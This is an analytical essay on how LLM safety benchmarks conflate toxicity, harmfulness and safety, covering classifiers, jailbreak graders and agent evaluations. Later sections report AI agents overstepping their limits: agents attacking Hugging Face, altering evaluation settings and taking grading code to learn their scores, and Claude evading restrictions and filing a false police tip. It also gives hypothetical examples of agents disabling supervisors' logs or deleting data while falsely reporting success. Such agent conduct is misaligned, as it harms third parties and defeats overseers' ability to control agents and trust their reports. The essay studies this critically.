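HELM, the collection of benchmarks released in 2022, made toxicity a routine measurement. Its developers ran Perspective on model outputs from all of its core text-generation tasks and reported the share classified as toxic. They used "toxicity" as an umbrella term for hate speech, violent speech and abusive language, and admitted they had no more precise definition, partly because one measurement had to work across very different tasks. They chose Perspective over newer classifiers because other researchers had already studied its faults.

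HELM made the three terms easier to merge by giving every model in its collection a toxicity score, although its developers did not call toxicity "safety" and kept bias and disinformation separate from it. A later offshoot, HELM Safety, does average several tests into one score. HELM's toxicity scores could change whenever Jigsaw updated Perspective. According to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), rescoring HELM's old outputs moved one model from 34th to 23rd place on expected maximum toxicity, while the least toxic models hardly moved.

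### Toxicity under the heading of safety

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model of that name, has a "Safety" chapter that reports tests of "three key dimensions of LM safety": truthfulness, toxicity and bias. The truthfulness test counts answers that are both true and informative. The toxicity test, ToxiGen, counts hateful or rude output about different groups of people. The bias test compares how positive a model's tone is towards each group.

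The three measures seem to capture different qualities. In the largest model, tuning for chat reduced toxic output from 24.60% to 0.01% but raised the share of true and informative answers only from 50.18% to 64.14%. ChatGPT did better on truthfulness, at 78.46%, and slightly worse on toxicity, at 0.20%. The chapter does not specify which measure should count for more.

None of the three tests checks whether a model helps with a crime. Meta covered that elsewhere in the chapter, by having people rate the replies to about 2,000 hostile prompts on illegal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and advice that calls for a professional. On the raters' five-point scale, 1 meant a severe safety violation and 2 a milder one. The top three points all meant no violation and differed mainly in how helpful the reply was, so the average rating mixes safety with helpfulness. Falcon, a rival model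 that gave very short replies, had about as few violations as one version of Llama 2, but its average rating was 3.88 against 4.45. Meta's developers labelled the average as a rating of both safety and helpfulness, and used the share of violations as their main measure.

On that measure, Llama 2 did relatively badly at professional advice, in part because it sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional", which counted as a violation. So a model with almost no detectable toxicity still had safety violations. The developers also warn that benchmarks can't fully show a model's effect on people, which would require studying finished products. The engineering sense of safety thus appears in the chapter as a caveat.

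*Code Llama* (2023), the report on a version of the model for writing computer programs, soon repeated the grouping, using truthfulness, toxicity and bias as its three "automatic safety benchmarks".

### A one-word verdict

Later in 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a model that classifies other models' conversations (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). It was trained to take a conversation and a written policy as input and output "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that the text violates. The model can classify the user's message and the assistant's reply separately. In the paper's example, a user's question about how to buy a tiger in America is labeled safe, while the assistant's suggestion to steal one from a zoo is labeled unsafe.

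The training data links this verdict to the older meaning of harmlessness. Inan and colleagues took opening messages from Anthropic's red-team conversations, had a Llama model write new replies, and asked Meta's own red team to label the results under six categories. One category, "Violence & Hate", covers both slurs and help with planning an attack, so the two get the same label. When a user says they intend to harm themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive. A company may have good reasons for this rule, but a supportive reply without a link is unsafe only because it breaks the policy.

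Inan and colleagues deliberately made the verdict depend on the policy. For some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the correct answer to "safe". This is useful to a developer who wants different rules, say for a novelist's writing tool. It also means the same words can go from unsafe to safe when someone removes a category from the policy.

They found no standard list of categories to follow, which made it hard to compare Llama Guard with older tools such as Perspective. For tools that return a separate score for each category, they took the highest:

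overall score = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the tool's own categories. They did not check whether the highest-scoring category matched what was wrong with the text. Suppose a message encourages self-harm and also contains an insult. Perspective, which has no category for self-harm, might score the insult at 0.8 and so get credit for recognising an unsafe message. The rule is defensible when the question is whether a filter would have stopped the message, but it makes a toxicity classifier look like a detector of danger in general. One of the two public tests was itself a dataset of toxicity labels, ToxicChat.

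OpenAI's system cards, which it publishes with new models, have reported a similar verdict on disallowed content, called "not_unsafe". It is the share of replies that an automated grader judged not to break the company's policies. The name is clumsy but more exact than "safe", because finding no violation doesn't establish that a reply is safe.

### Why the merger was convenient

Much of this history comes from one company, because most of the researchers who wrote the chatbot papers worked at Facebook, which became Meta. Other companies may have adopted the same vocabulary in other ways, but the practical reasons for merging the terms would apply almost anywhere.

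Tools were one reason. Researchers who needed to score millions of texts could use Jigsaw's Perspective for free but couldn't change what it counted as toxic, so they adopted Jigsaw's definition, as Rauh and colleagues observe. Perspective also ignored context, which Hartmann and colleagues criticise too, so the researchers' scores couldn't distinguish "I agree with you!" after a joke from the same words after a slur. Rauh and colleagues also mention that Perspective gave an odd result on unfamiliar material, rating a collection of books as more toxic on average than news or Wikipedia.

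Developers also organised their work around a single quality. For Llama 2, annotators compared replies and chose the "safest" according to a set of guidelines, and Meta used their choices to train one safety reward model, which steered the chatbot during training. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights and creative writing, attacked the model in red-team exercises, and the developers used their findings in the same safety training. The final decision to release the model or not was a yes-or-no choice, regardless of how many qualities had been tested.

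Combining the three terms causes few problems in a filter. A product has to either show a reply or block it, and a company may well want to block both slurs and bomb recipes. Llama Guard even gives the reason on the second line of its output. But if someone drops that line and publishes a count of the verdicts as a measure of a model's safety, readers can't tell how many were for slurs and how many were for bomb recipes. Chehbouni and colleagues raised this objection to the "safety bundle" in Anthropic's data.

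Merging the terms also influenced what people tested. For offence, researchers had datasets, classifiers and an easy question to ask crowdworkers. In 2021 they had none of these for dangerous advice, although Dinan and colleagues had named it as one of their three problems. Once the existing tests were called "safety" tests, it was easy to overlook the lack of one for dangerous advice.

### Toxicity benchmarks in 2026

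The three terms are still not clearly separated. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) covers "safety and toxicity benchmarks", which it describes as measuring a model's "tendency to output harmful content", so all three terms appear in one definition. Its overview of 23 benchmarks has a "safety dimension" column with entries such as toxicity, harmfulness, gender bias, over-refusal and "comprehensive safety". The paper acknowledges that toxicity and harmful content have no consistent definitions.

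In a good test of what the mixture hides, they asked five models to *summarise* each prompt from four benchmarks instead of responding to it. The models are old, but the experiment is more about the benchmarks than the models. The table shows the share of outputs that count against two of the models on each benchmark.

| What the benchmark counts | GPT-3.5 Turbo, usual task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, summary | Mistral 7B, usual task | Mistral 7B, summary |
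|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output on hateful prompts (ToxiGen) | 1.5% | 29.0% | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| Toxic output on toxic prompts (*RealToxicityPrompts*) | 3.2% | 18.1% | 5.9% | 24.4% |
| Failure to refuse (DoNotAnswer) | 8.0% | 62.5% | 25.1% | 59.0% |
| Carrying out a harmful request (HarmBench) | 39.0% | 25.0% | 89.0% | 13.0% |

Gugg and colleagues conclude that a single fixed task is a poor measure of a model's safety, and they worry about companies that use models to summarise text. They treat HarmBench, where the figures fell, as an exception that depends on the model.

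A simpler explanation is probably that the models had instructions to capture the core intent of each input and not to carry it out. A faithful summary of a hateful sentence repeats some of the hate, so a toxicity classifier flags it. "The user wants instructions for making a bomb" is not a refusal, so DoNotAnswer counts it as a failure. HarmBench does not, because the summary doesn't help anyone make a bomb. On this reading, the models became more toxic, less inclined to refuse and less harmful, which would be contradictory only if the four benchmarks measured the same thing. Whether the repeated hate matters depends on the use. A content moderator would want it in the summary, while a school might not.

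Gugg and colleagues also ran all four benchmarks' classifiers over every response and measured how often each pair agreed, corrected for chance (1 is perfect agreement). Two classifiers check for toxic language (Perspective and ToxiGen's) and two check for refusal or harmful help (DoNotAnswer's and HarmBench's). Agreement varied with which types were paired.

| Responses from | The two toxicity classifiers | The refusal and harmful-help classifiers | Highest agreement in a mixed pair |
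|---|---|---|---|
| *RealToxicityPrompts* | 0.331 | 0.078 | 0.031 |
| ToxiGen | 0.080 | 0.069 | 0.062 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.118 | 0.185 | 0.024 |
| HarmBench | 0.119 | 0.384 | 0.037 |

Classifiers of the same kind agree more than classifiers of different kinds on every benchmark, although the gap is small on ToxiGen. Gugg and colleagues attribute the two highest figures to shared training data or similar designs. That may be part of the explanation, but one would also expect classifiers of the same kind to agree more if toxicity and harmfulness are different things. None of the figures is high. This statistic tends towards zero when one classifier flags far more responses than another, so the low values don't prove that the classifiers detect their own constructs poorly.

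### Safe in the sense of staying under control

Meanwhile, "safe" has acquired another meaning. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a published document describing how the company wants its model to behave, treats being safe as separate from avoiding harm. The document uses "safe" to mean not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. Anthropic's reasoning is that training is imperfect, so a model could end up with bad values without anyone noticing, and people need to be able to find and fix the problem. The "loss of control" axis in xAI's system card covers a similar worry.

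A system can fail at this kind of safety while meeting all the others. Suppose an AI agent assigned to speed up a company's software switches off the activity log its supervisors read, because the log slows the software down. The agent has not insulted anyone or helped with a crime, and it may not have hurt anyone, but it is unsafe in Anthropic's sense. Its messages would not fall under any of Llama Guard's original six categories. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose but accepts correction is harmful without being unsafe in Anthropic's sense.

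## Which failures does each term catch, and which does it miss?

In the engineering sense, a chatbot that gives patients wrong doses can be unsafe even if it writes politely. The table shows whether each of ten outputs and actions is toxic, harmful or unsafe under the working definitions. Because unsafety is a property of a system in use, the last column gives the condition on which the unsafety verdict depends.

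| Output or action | Toxic? | Harmful? | Does it make the system unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A courteous, accurate answer that helps with a serious crime | No. Nothing in it is rude | Yes. It helps someone do harm | Yes, if the public can get such answers and they add to what criminals already know |
| A willing answer to the same request that is useless in practice | No, unless it also insults the reader | Only under a policy that forbids trying to help | Hardly, though a stronger model might succeed |
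| Friendly profanity ("Damn, that's a good essay") | No. Few readers would feel attacked | No. It offends almost nobody | No |
| A slur quoted in a history lesson | Mostly not. The lesson explains the word, though it may still upset some readers | No. It insults nobody and helps nobody do harm | Not in a classroom, but possibly in an app for small children |
| An insult in fiction that the user requested | No. One character insults another | No. The user asked for it | No |
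| A confident wrong drug dose | No. It reads like good advice | Yes. The advice is dangerous | Yes, if enough patients receive it unchecked |
| Polite advice to turn down older job applicants | Usually not. It attacks nobody to their face | Yes. It helps an employer discriminate | Yes, if employers act on it and lost jobs count as harm |
| Warm agreement with a user's delusion | No. The user may feel understood | Yes. It can lead the user into danger | Yes, if vulnerable people use the system |
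| A bare refusal to someone in crisis | No. It is cold but not hostile | Disputed. It withholds help but gives no dangerous advice | Yes, if people turn to the system in emergencies |
| An agent that politely deletes the wrong database | No. Its messages are courteous | Not as a reply. The damage is in the action | Yes, unless a backup limits the loss |

Toxicity misses all six serious failures in the table: the crime, the dose, the hiring advice, the delusion, the refusal and the database. Harmfulness clearly covers the first four, but it is doubtful whether it covers the refusal or the database. Unsafety can cover all six, but only if the evaluator knows how people use the system, which a test of replies doesn't show.

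The cases in the table are awkward ones. Ordinary abuse is simpler, since a chatbot that threatens to hurt a user is toxic, harmful and probably unsafe. The table therefore shows that the verdicts can differ, but not how often they do. Experiments give a better idea of how often, although they test classifiers and judges, which can make mistakes even when the definition is clear.

### Civil text that does damage

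Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, tested whether a toxicity classifier could detect when a model fulfils a request that it might be expected to refuse. They assembled 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories that range from harassment and fraud to legal advice. They labelled 7,040 replies from various models by hand as fulfilling or refusing the request, and used 4,400 of these labels to test automatic graders. For Perspective, the toxicity classifier, they counted a score above 0.5 as a sign that the reply had fulfilled the request.

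Perspective flagged 1.4% of the replies that fulfilled a request and 0.6% of the refusals. Its agreement with the human labels, corrected for chance, was 0.011, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.37 for a search for refusal phrases and 0.81 for a small language model trained on some of the human labels. If the 4,400 replies included the same share of fulfilled requests as the full set, about 1,340 of them gave the help requested, and Perspective flagged about 19 of these.

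Jigsaw built Perspective to find rude comments, and helpful answers are usually polite, even when the person asking is a criminal, so this isn't a defect in the tool. The result also doesn't show that Perspective missed 98.6% of the harm, because the labels record only whether a reply fulfilled the request. Many developers let their models answer some of these requests, such as those for legal advice.

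Prejudice is closer to what toxicity classifiers are meant to find, but they often miss it when it is politely worded. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 with about five million queries. One of its datasets contained 7,800 sentences from ToxiGen, half of them hateful, mostly without slurs or threats. One such sentence ties a person's worth to the amount of pigment in their skin. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the others. OpenAI's moderation service missed 33.2% and wrongly flagged 5.6%. Perspective missed only 20.9% on longer online comments, which are closer to the text Jigsaw trained it on.

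Perspective missed polite hate partly because of the threshold. Given one hateful and one harmless sentence from ToxiGen, it scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, but most of the hateful sentences still scored below the threshold. A website could lower the threshold to catch more of them, but it would also get more false alarms.

A lower cut-off might still miss the hiring advice. "Older applicants tend to leave within a year or two" contains no hostile word, and the employer who reads it has no reason to leave the conversation. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how stable LLM judges' verdicts are, includes a toxicity policy that covers "seemingly neutral statements that serve to marginalize or harm specific groups". Under that policy the advice is toxic even if it offends no reader. But this wider definition turns toxicity into a kind of harmfulness, so a low score no longer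 measures rudeness specifically.

Checking the text a model produces cannot measure who loses a job because of that text. In 2022, Rauh and colleagues reviewed 17 benchmarks and found none that directly measured whether a model leads to an unfair distribution of jobs, loans or other resources.

### Rude words that do no damage

Toxicity classifiers also raise false alarms. Two members of the *Lost in Moderation* team read a sample of 928 false alarms from the five services and sorted them by cause. They attributed 23% of Perspective's false alarms to slurs in text that was not hateful and 9% to counter-speech, in which someone challenges a hateful remark and often repeats part of it. A history lesson that quotes a slur could easily cause the same error. They thought another 13% were hateful texts that the dataset had mislabeled, so the measured error rates are somewhat uncertain.

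Merely mentioning a minority can raise a sentence's score. The same team replaced words for majority groups with words for minority groups, for example changing "my straight neighbour" to "my gay neighbour". Using "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. That rise would take a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, past the usual threshold of 0.5. Google's Natural Language service produced the most extreme result. It flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, but only half of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

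Friendly profanity causes similar problems, because particular words strongly affect classifiers' scores. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) tested comments in which the word "not" reverses an insult, as in "you are not an idiot". Perspective correctly classified only 0.3% of one set of these comments as non-toxic. This shows that a negation can have little effect on the score, but it isn't Perspective's error rate on ordinary text, because the researchers apparently used Perspective's own scores to build the set.

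These errors come from the classifier, and a better one could avoid them. A classifier that reads the whole lesson could learn that a teacher who quotes a slur isn't attacking anyone. But improving the classifier wouldn't help it catch the wrong dose, because even a perfect toxicity classifier would correctly give it a score near zero.

### Compliance that helps nobody

A test of harmfulness should catch a polite answer that helps with a crime. It should also recognise when a model agrees to help but produces nothing useful. Many early jailbreak studies counted any reply without a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, give an example in which the model swears cheerfully, agrees to the request and then returns scrambled pieces of the question. Two existing graders counted this as a complete success.

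The researchers' own grader, StrongREJECT, uses an LLM judge to decide whether the reply is a refusal, then to rate how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The researchers convert these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A willing reply rated 2 out of 5 for being specific (0.25) and 4 out of 5 for being convincing (0.75) scores 0.50. The scrambled reply would get the lowest rating on both and score 0, the same as a refusal.

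To test the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies from four models on the same scale and took the median rating for each reply. The table compares these medians with the scores from three of the graders they tested.

| Grader | Average score minus human rating | Average error, all replies | Average error, replies that people rated above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 |
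| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 |
| StrongREJECT with an LLM judge | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 |

The search for refusal phrases greatly exaggerated the harm. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, so methods that produced less useful answers tended to look more effective. The moderation service underestimated the harm. Its overall error looks modest because it scored harmless replies correctly, but on replies that people judged harmful, its average error was 0.761, which means it scored most of them close to zero.

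Souly and colleagues chose questions that someone with internet access could answer well in under an hour. This made the replies easy to judge, but the human ratings are weaker evidence about requests for rare expert knowledge, where an untrained rater may not recognise a wrong answer.

Later work found the same gap between a model's willingness to answer and the usefulness of its answers. To avoid judging dangerous answers, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, then applied jailbreaks and marked the answers. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared graders on eight jailbreaks and three small models. A search for refusal phrases counted 68.3% of attacks as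 successful, while an LLM judge using StrongREJECT's criteria counted 26.8%. For one method the figures were 96.0% and 2.7%, and on one of the models more than half of that method's final answers only restated the request. Nobody has checked this judge against human labels, so its figures are estimates too.

Developers can't assume such answers will stay useless as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. A test that records only whether an answer was useful would miss a weak model's tendency to comply with harmful requests, which will matter more in its successor.

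It is also uncertain how much a useful answer adds to real danger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised untrained people's accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where access did not raise the share of novices who completed the main series of tasks. Access did help with one step, and so few people in either group completed the series that the trial could have missed a real effect. The two results are compatible, because answering questions is only part of the work.

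Judges also disagree about where harm begins. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), Al Hasan and Biswas found that two LLM judges again agreed about refusals, on 97.9% of 2,376 replies from Gemini, but one labelled 6.4% of the replies as unsafe compliance and the other 17.4%. The stricter judge flagged 147 of the 152 replies that the other had flagged, and 266 more, so the two seem to apply much the same criteria with different thresholds.

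### Bad advice and bad refusals

Refusal tests are poorly suited to finding wrong drug doses. *SORRY-Bench* counts any substantive answer in its medical advice category against the model, so a correct dose and a fatal one would get the same mark. Gemini 1.5 Flash got a perfect result in the five advice categories by refusing every request. A developer may have good reasons for wanting that, but the result doesn't measure the quality of a medical chatbot. To find wrong doses, a tester has to check the model's answers against a pharmacist's or an official table.

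Delusions are harder to check because there is no reference table for them. Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are sending messages through the television, and the chatbot replies that the user was brave to notice. Asking users whether a reply offended them would miss this failure, because the user may be delighted with the reply.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a test of how models reply to users who show signs of psychosis. The test scores each reply on several criteria, such as whether it embellishes the user's beliefs and whether it fails to refer the user to help. Chance-corrected agreement with the consensus of human raters was 0.75 for the best of three LLM judges, 0.56 for the worst and 0.74 for a majority vote of all three.

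On single criteria, the agreement between the graders' vote and the human raters ranged from 0.97 for a missing referral to 0.34 for embellishment. An automatic test could therefore reliably detect whether a chatbot gives out helpline numbers but often be wrong about whether it embellishes the delusion. These figures don't show how often chatbots agree with delusions.

A bare refusal has the opposite problem, because many tests reward it. If someone writes that they can't go on and the model replies "I can't help with that", a refusal rate counts this as a success whenever the prompt is on the list of harmful requests. *TriEval* automatically gives any reply containing a refusal phrase a toxicity score of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, without sending it to the LLM judge. The list of phrases includes the word "harmful", so "Immigrants are harmful to this country" would also score 0.05. The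 judge scores all other replies from "completely harmless" to "extremely toxic or harmful", which combines toxicity and harmfulness in one number.

Whether a bare refusal is *harmful* depends on the definition. It is only unhelpful under Anthropic's early account, but it violates Llama Guard's original policy if the user intends self-harm and the reply doesn't link to health resources.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) offers a way to score such replies without settling the dispute. It rates a refusal on four points: whether it declines, rests on sound psychology, points to outside help and is relevant to what the person wrote. A bare refusal passes on the first and does badly on the rest. The researchers had two people rate 50 replies each and compared their ratings with an LLM judge's. The judge agreed closely with both people about refusals and referrals. On psychological soundness, rated from 1 to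 5, it came within one point of one person's rating only 74% of the time and the other's 70%, and it gave higher ratings than both. As in the psychosis test, the judge detected referrals well but was less reliable at recognising good support.

### Actions instead of answers

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to clear out old test data. The agent deletes the customer records instead, then politely reports that the job is done. The agent itself did the damage, but the request was legitimate and the report is neither rude nor harmful under the working definition.

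Extending the definition to cover actions seems sensible, but the grader would then have to look for evidence in the activity log and the state of the database. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their boundaries, compares LLM judges with human annotators. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed well with people about agents reading files (0.85, corrected for chance) and less well about whether agents had followed instructions (0.37). Its agreement was no better than chance on damage to the surrounding system (−0.01) and on using up the system's resources (−0.02).

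The paper explains the negative figures mostly by the rarity of these violations. A made-up example shows how this happens. Of 1,000 runs, people find violations in 10, and the judge flags 10 different ones. The two agree on the other 980 runs, or 98%. Two graders who each flagged 1% of the runs at random would agree 0.99² + 0.01² = 98.02% of the time. The corrected agreement is therefore

(0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ −0.01

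The judge missed every violation despite 98% raw agreement with the human raters, and these rare cases are the ones that matter for an agent with access to a database. Because violations are rare, a few mistakes can greatly lower chance-corrected agreement. Even so, a value of zero or below means that the judge and the raters identified the same violations no more often than chance would predict.

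Two incidents in 2026 showed that this kind of failure also happens outside benchmarks. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the break-in and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, the Los Angeles Times reported, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

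Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. A filter that screens requests might have flagged the evaluation because it tested hacking skills, but it would also flag every legitimate security test. Checking the agents' messages for rude language would probably have found nothing important. The danger came from what the agents could access and how they worked together.

The other incident did less damage. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one of these cases, in July, which Fortune covered, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and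 the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A false tip can be civil in tone. On a real website, it could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, but the same words on a mock website would have no effect. A score based only on the text can't distinguish the two cases.

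### What single outputs leave out

When testers score one output at a time, all three terms miss harm that appears only in aggregate, which Rauh and colleagues distinguish from harm in a single output. Their example is the phrase "he was a doctor", which is harmless by itself. If a model writes 1,000 stories about doctors and makes 950 of them men, every story passes, but together they repeat a stereotype. Testers can measure this by comparing many outputs, as most of the 17 benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues examined did. Tests of toxicity and refusal have mostly scored single replies.

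Harm that builds up in one person over many conversations is harder to detect. Suppose the user with the talking television writes to the chatbot every night for two months. Each reply only offers sympathy, such as "That sounds frightening", and breaks no policy. By the end, the user may be more certain of the messages and may have stopped talking to their family. A test that scores each reply separately would report a violation rate of 0%. An evaluator would have to follow the same person over time to detect the harm.

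A test that samples each prompt once can make a model look much harder to misuse than it is for someone who keeps asking. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an old model, 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one reply to each, their judge found no useful harmful answers. With 100 replies to each, it found at least one for half of the requests, though an informal reading by one of the researchers put the figure at 42%. As with the 25 continuations in *RealToxicityPrompts*, taking more samples makes a rare failure more likely to appear. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing at least one harmful reply.

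Harm also depends on who is using the system. Advice on fasting that suits a healthy adult could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and Rauh and colleagues note that testers usually know nothing about the reader. Testers can write such facts into their prompts, but real users often don't mention them. The person harmed may not be the reader. Rauh and colleagues cite a news report that Israel arrested a Palestinian because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". A toxicity classifier might have repeated the mistake by flagging the translation as a threat.

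People usually defend tests of outputs as cheap and as an early warning. Souly and colleagues could test a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their prompts in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. A developer can run such a test on every new version of a model before anyone uses it, while reports of real injuries come late and are often incomplete.

The reply holds when the failure is visible in the text, someone has checked the grader against human judgments on that kind of text, and the prompts resemble what users write. If a new version gives ten times as many wrong doses as the last one, the developer has good reason to delay its release, even without knowing anything about particular patients. A good result is weaker evidence because the test may not include the failure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks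 and found that 81% covered only known kinds of risk and just 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

Yu and colleagues also suggest a way to make the warnings more realistic, by weighting each result by how often such requests occur.

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, these topics made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. The formula multiplies each topic's share of requests by the fraction the model doesn't refuse. By this calculation, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 91,000 messages and a sexual one about once in 111. (The paper gives about one in 830 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) Exposure therefore differs about 800-fold, although the refusal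 rates differ by only 13 percentage points. The calculation treats every refusal as a good outcome and ignores severity, so this difference doesn't measure the relative importance of the two topics.

Early warnings about agents have to come from a source other than the text. A company that wants to prevent another false police tip can restrict which websites its agents can reach, require approval before they submit anything, and check the logs for what they did.

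## Do benchmarks named for safety measure one thing?

Two tests can disagree about a single reply and still rank models in the same order. A developer that trains its models not to insult people will probably also train them not to explain how to build a bomb, so the models that do well on a toxicity test may also do well on a harmfulness test. If that held for most models, one score could summarize both fairly well, even though the constructs differ. Several teams have looked for this pattern by comparing many models' scores across benchmarks.

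### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They tested 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test results that varied most between models. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score.

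Ren and colleagues judged what counts as a close correlation by comparison with the capability tests, which correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. The correlation with capability was 0.787 for MT-Bench, where an LLM judge grades conversations, and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Both scores also rose with the amount of computation used in training. Ren and colleagues worried that a company could train a larger model and advertise the resulting gain as progress on safety, and they took their title from this concern.

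These two examples are easy to criticize because both tests reward whatever reply people prefer, which few people would call safety. A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still measure something relevant to safety. A model that knows more pharmacology gives fewer wrong doses, which benefits patients whether or not the developer was thinking about safety. But the score on such a benchmark can't be evidence of safety work beyond making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

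### Item response theory

A total score hides which questions a model passed. *Item response theory*, a set of methods from educational testing, uses this information. It treats each model as a test-taker and each prompt as an item, and in its two-parameter form the chance of a pass is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's ability is θ. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. On a refusal test, a pass means refusing, so "ability" is just a readiness to refuse. The table works through three invented items.

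| Item | Chance of a pass when θ = 1 | Chance of a pass when θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 73% | 27% |
| a = 3, b = 0 | 95% | 5% |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 50% | 12% |

Raising the discrimination from 1 to 3 pulls the two models apart, while raising the difficulty lowers both their chances.

*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI evaluation, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different estimates of ability in this sense. If a test consists of the first two items in the table, a model that passes only the sharper item and a model that passes only the blunter one both score 50%. But the most likely ability is about 0.45 for the first model and −0.45 for the second, because the sharper item carries more information.

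The formula gives each model a single ability, so researchers can use it to test whether a benchmark measures one thing. A benchmark might mix requests for weapon designs with requests for copyrighted song lyrics. If a single tendency to refuse explains how models respond to both, a model's record on weapons should help predict its record on lyrics. If not, a version of the formula with two abilities per model will predict better. A version with more abilities always fits known data at least as well, so researchers usually hide some of the responses, fit each version to the rest and compare how well they predict the hidden ones.

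### Benchmarks that share a label

Desai and colleagues studied 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, using rank correlations and item response theory. Benchmark makers describe their constructs in many different ways, so the researchers sorted the safety benchmarks under seven labels of their own: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. They excluded four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and the four whose rankings had disagreed with HELM's, then analysed the remaining 48.

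Scores on capability benchmarks with the same label, such as reasoning or knowledge, were mostly correlated, but scores on many safety benchmarks with the same label were not. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations between pairs of benchmarks were often close to zero or negative, so a model could do well on one refusal test and badly on another. The average correlation within a label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. This gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among newer ones, so old models don't explain it.

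For 37 benchmarks with pass-or-fail items, Desai and colleagues also checked whether a model needs a separate ability for each benchmark in a pair. They hid a fifth of the responses, predicted them, and measured the predictions by AUC, here the chance that a passing response has a higher predicted probability of passing than a failing one. When both benchmarks had the same label, separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.032 for safety and 0.012 for capability. Both gains are small. Even for safety, separate abilities put only about three more in every hundred pairs of passing and failing responses in the right order.

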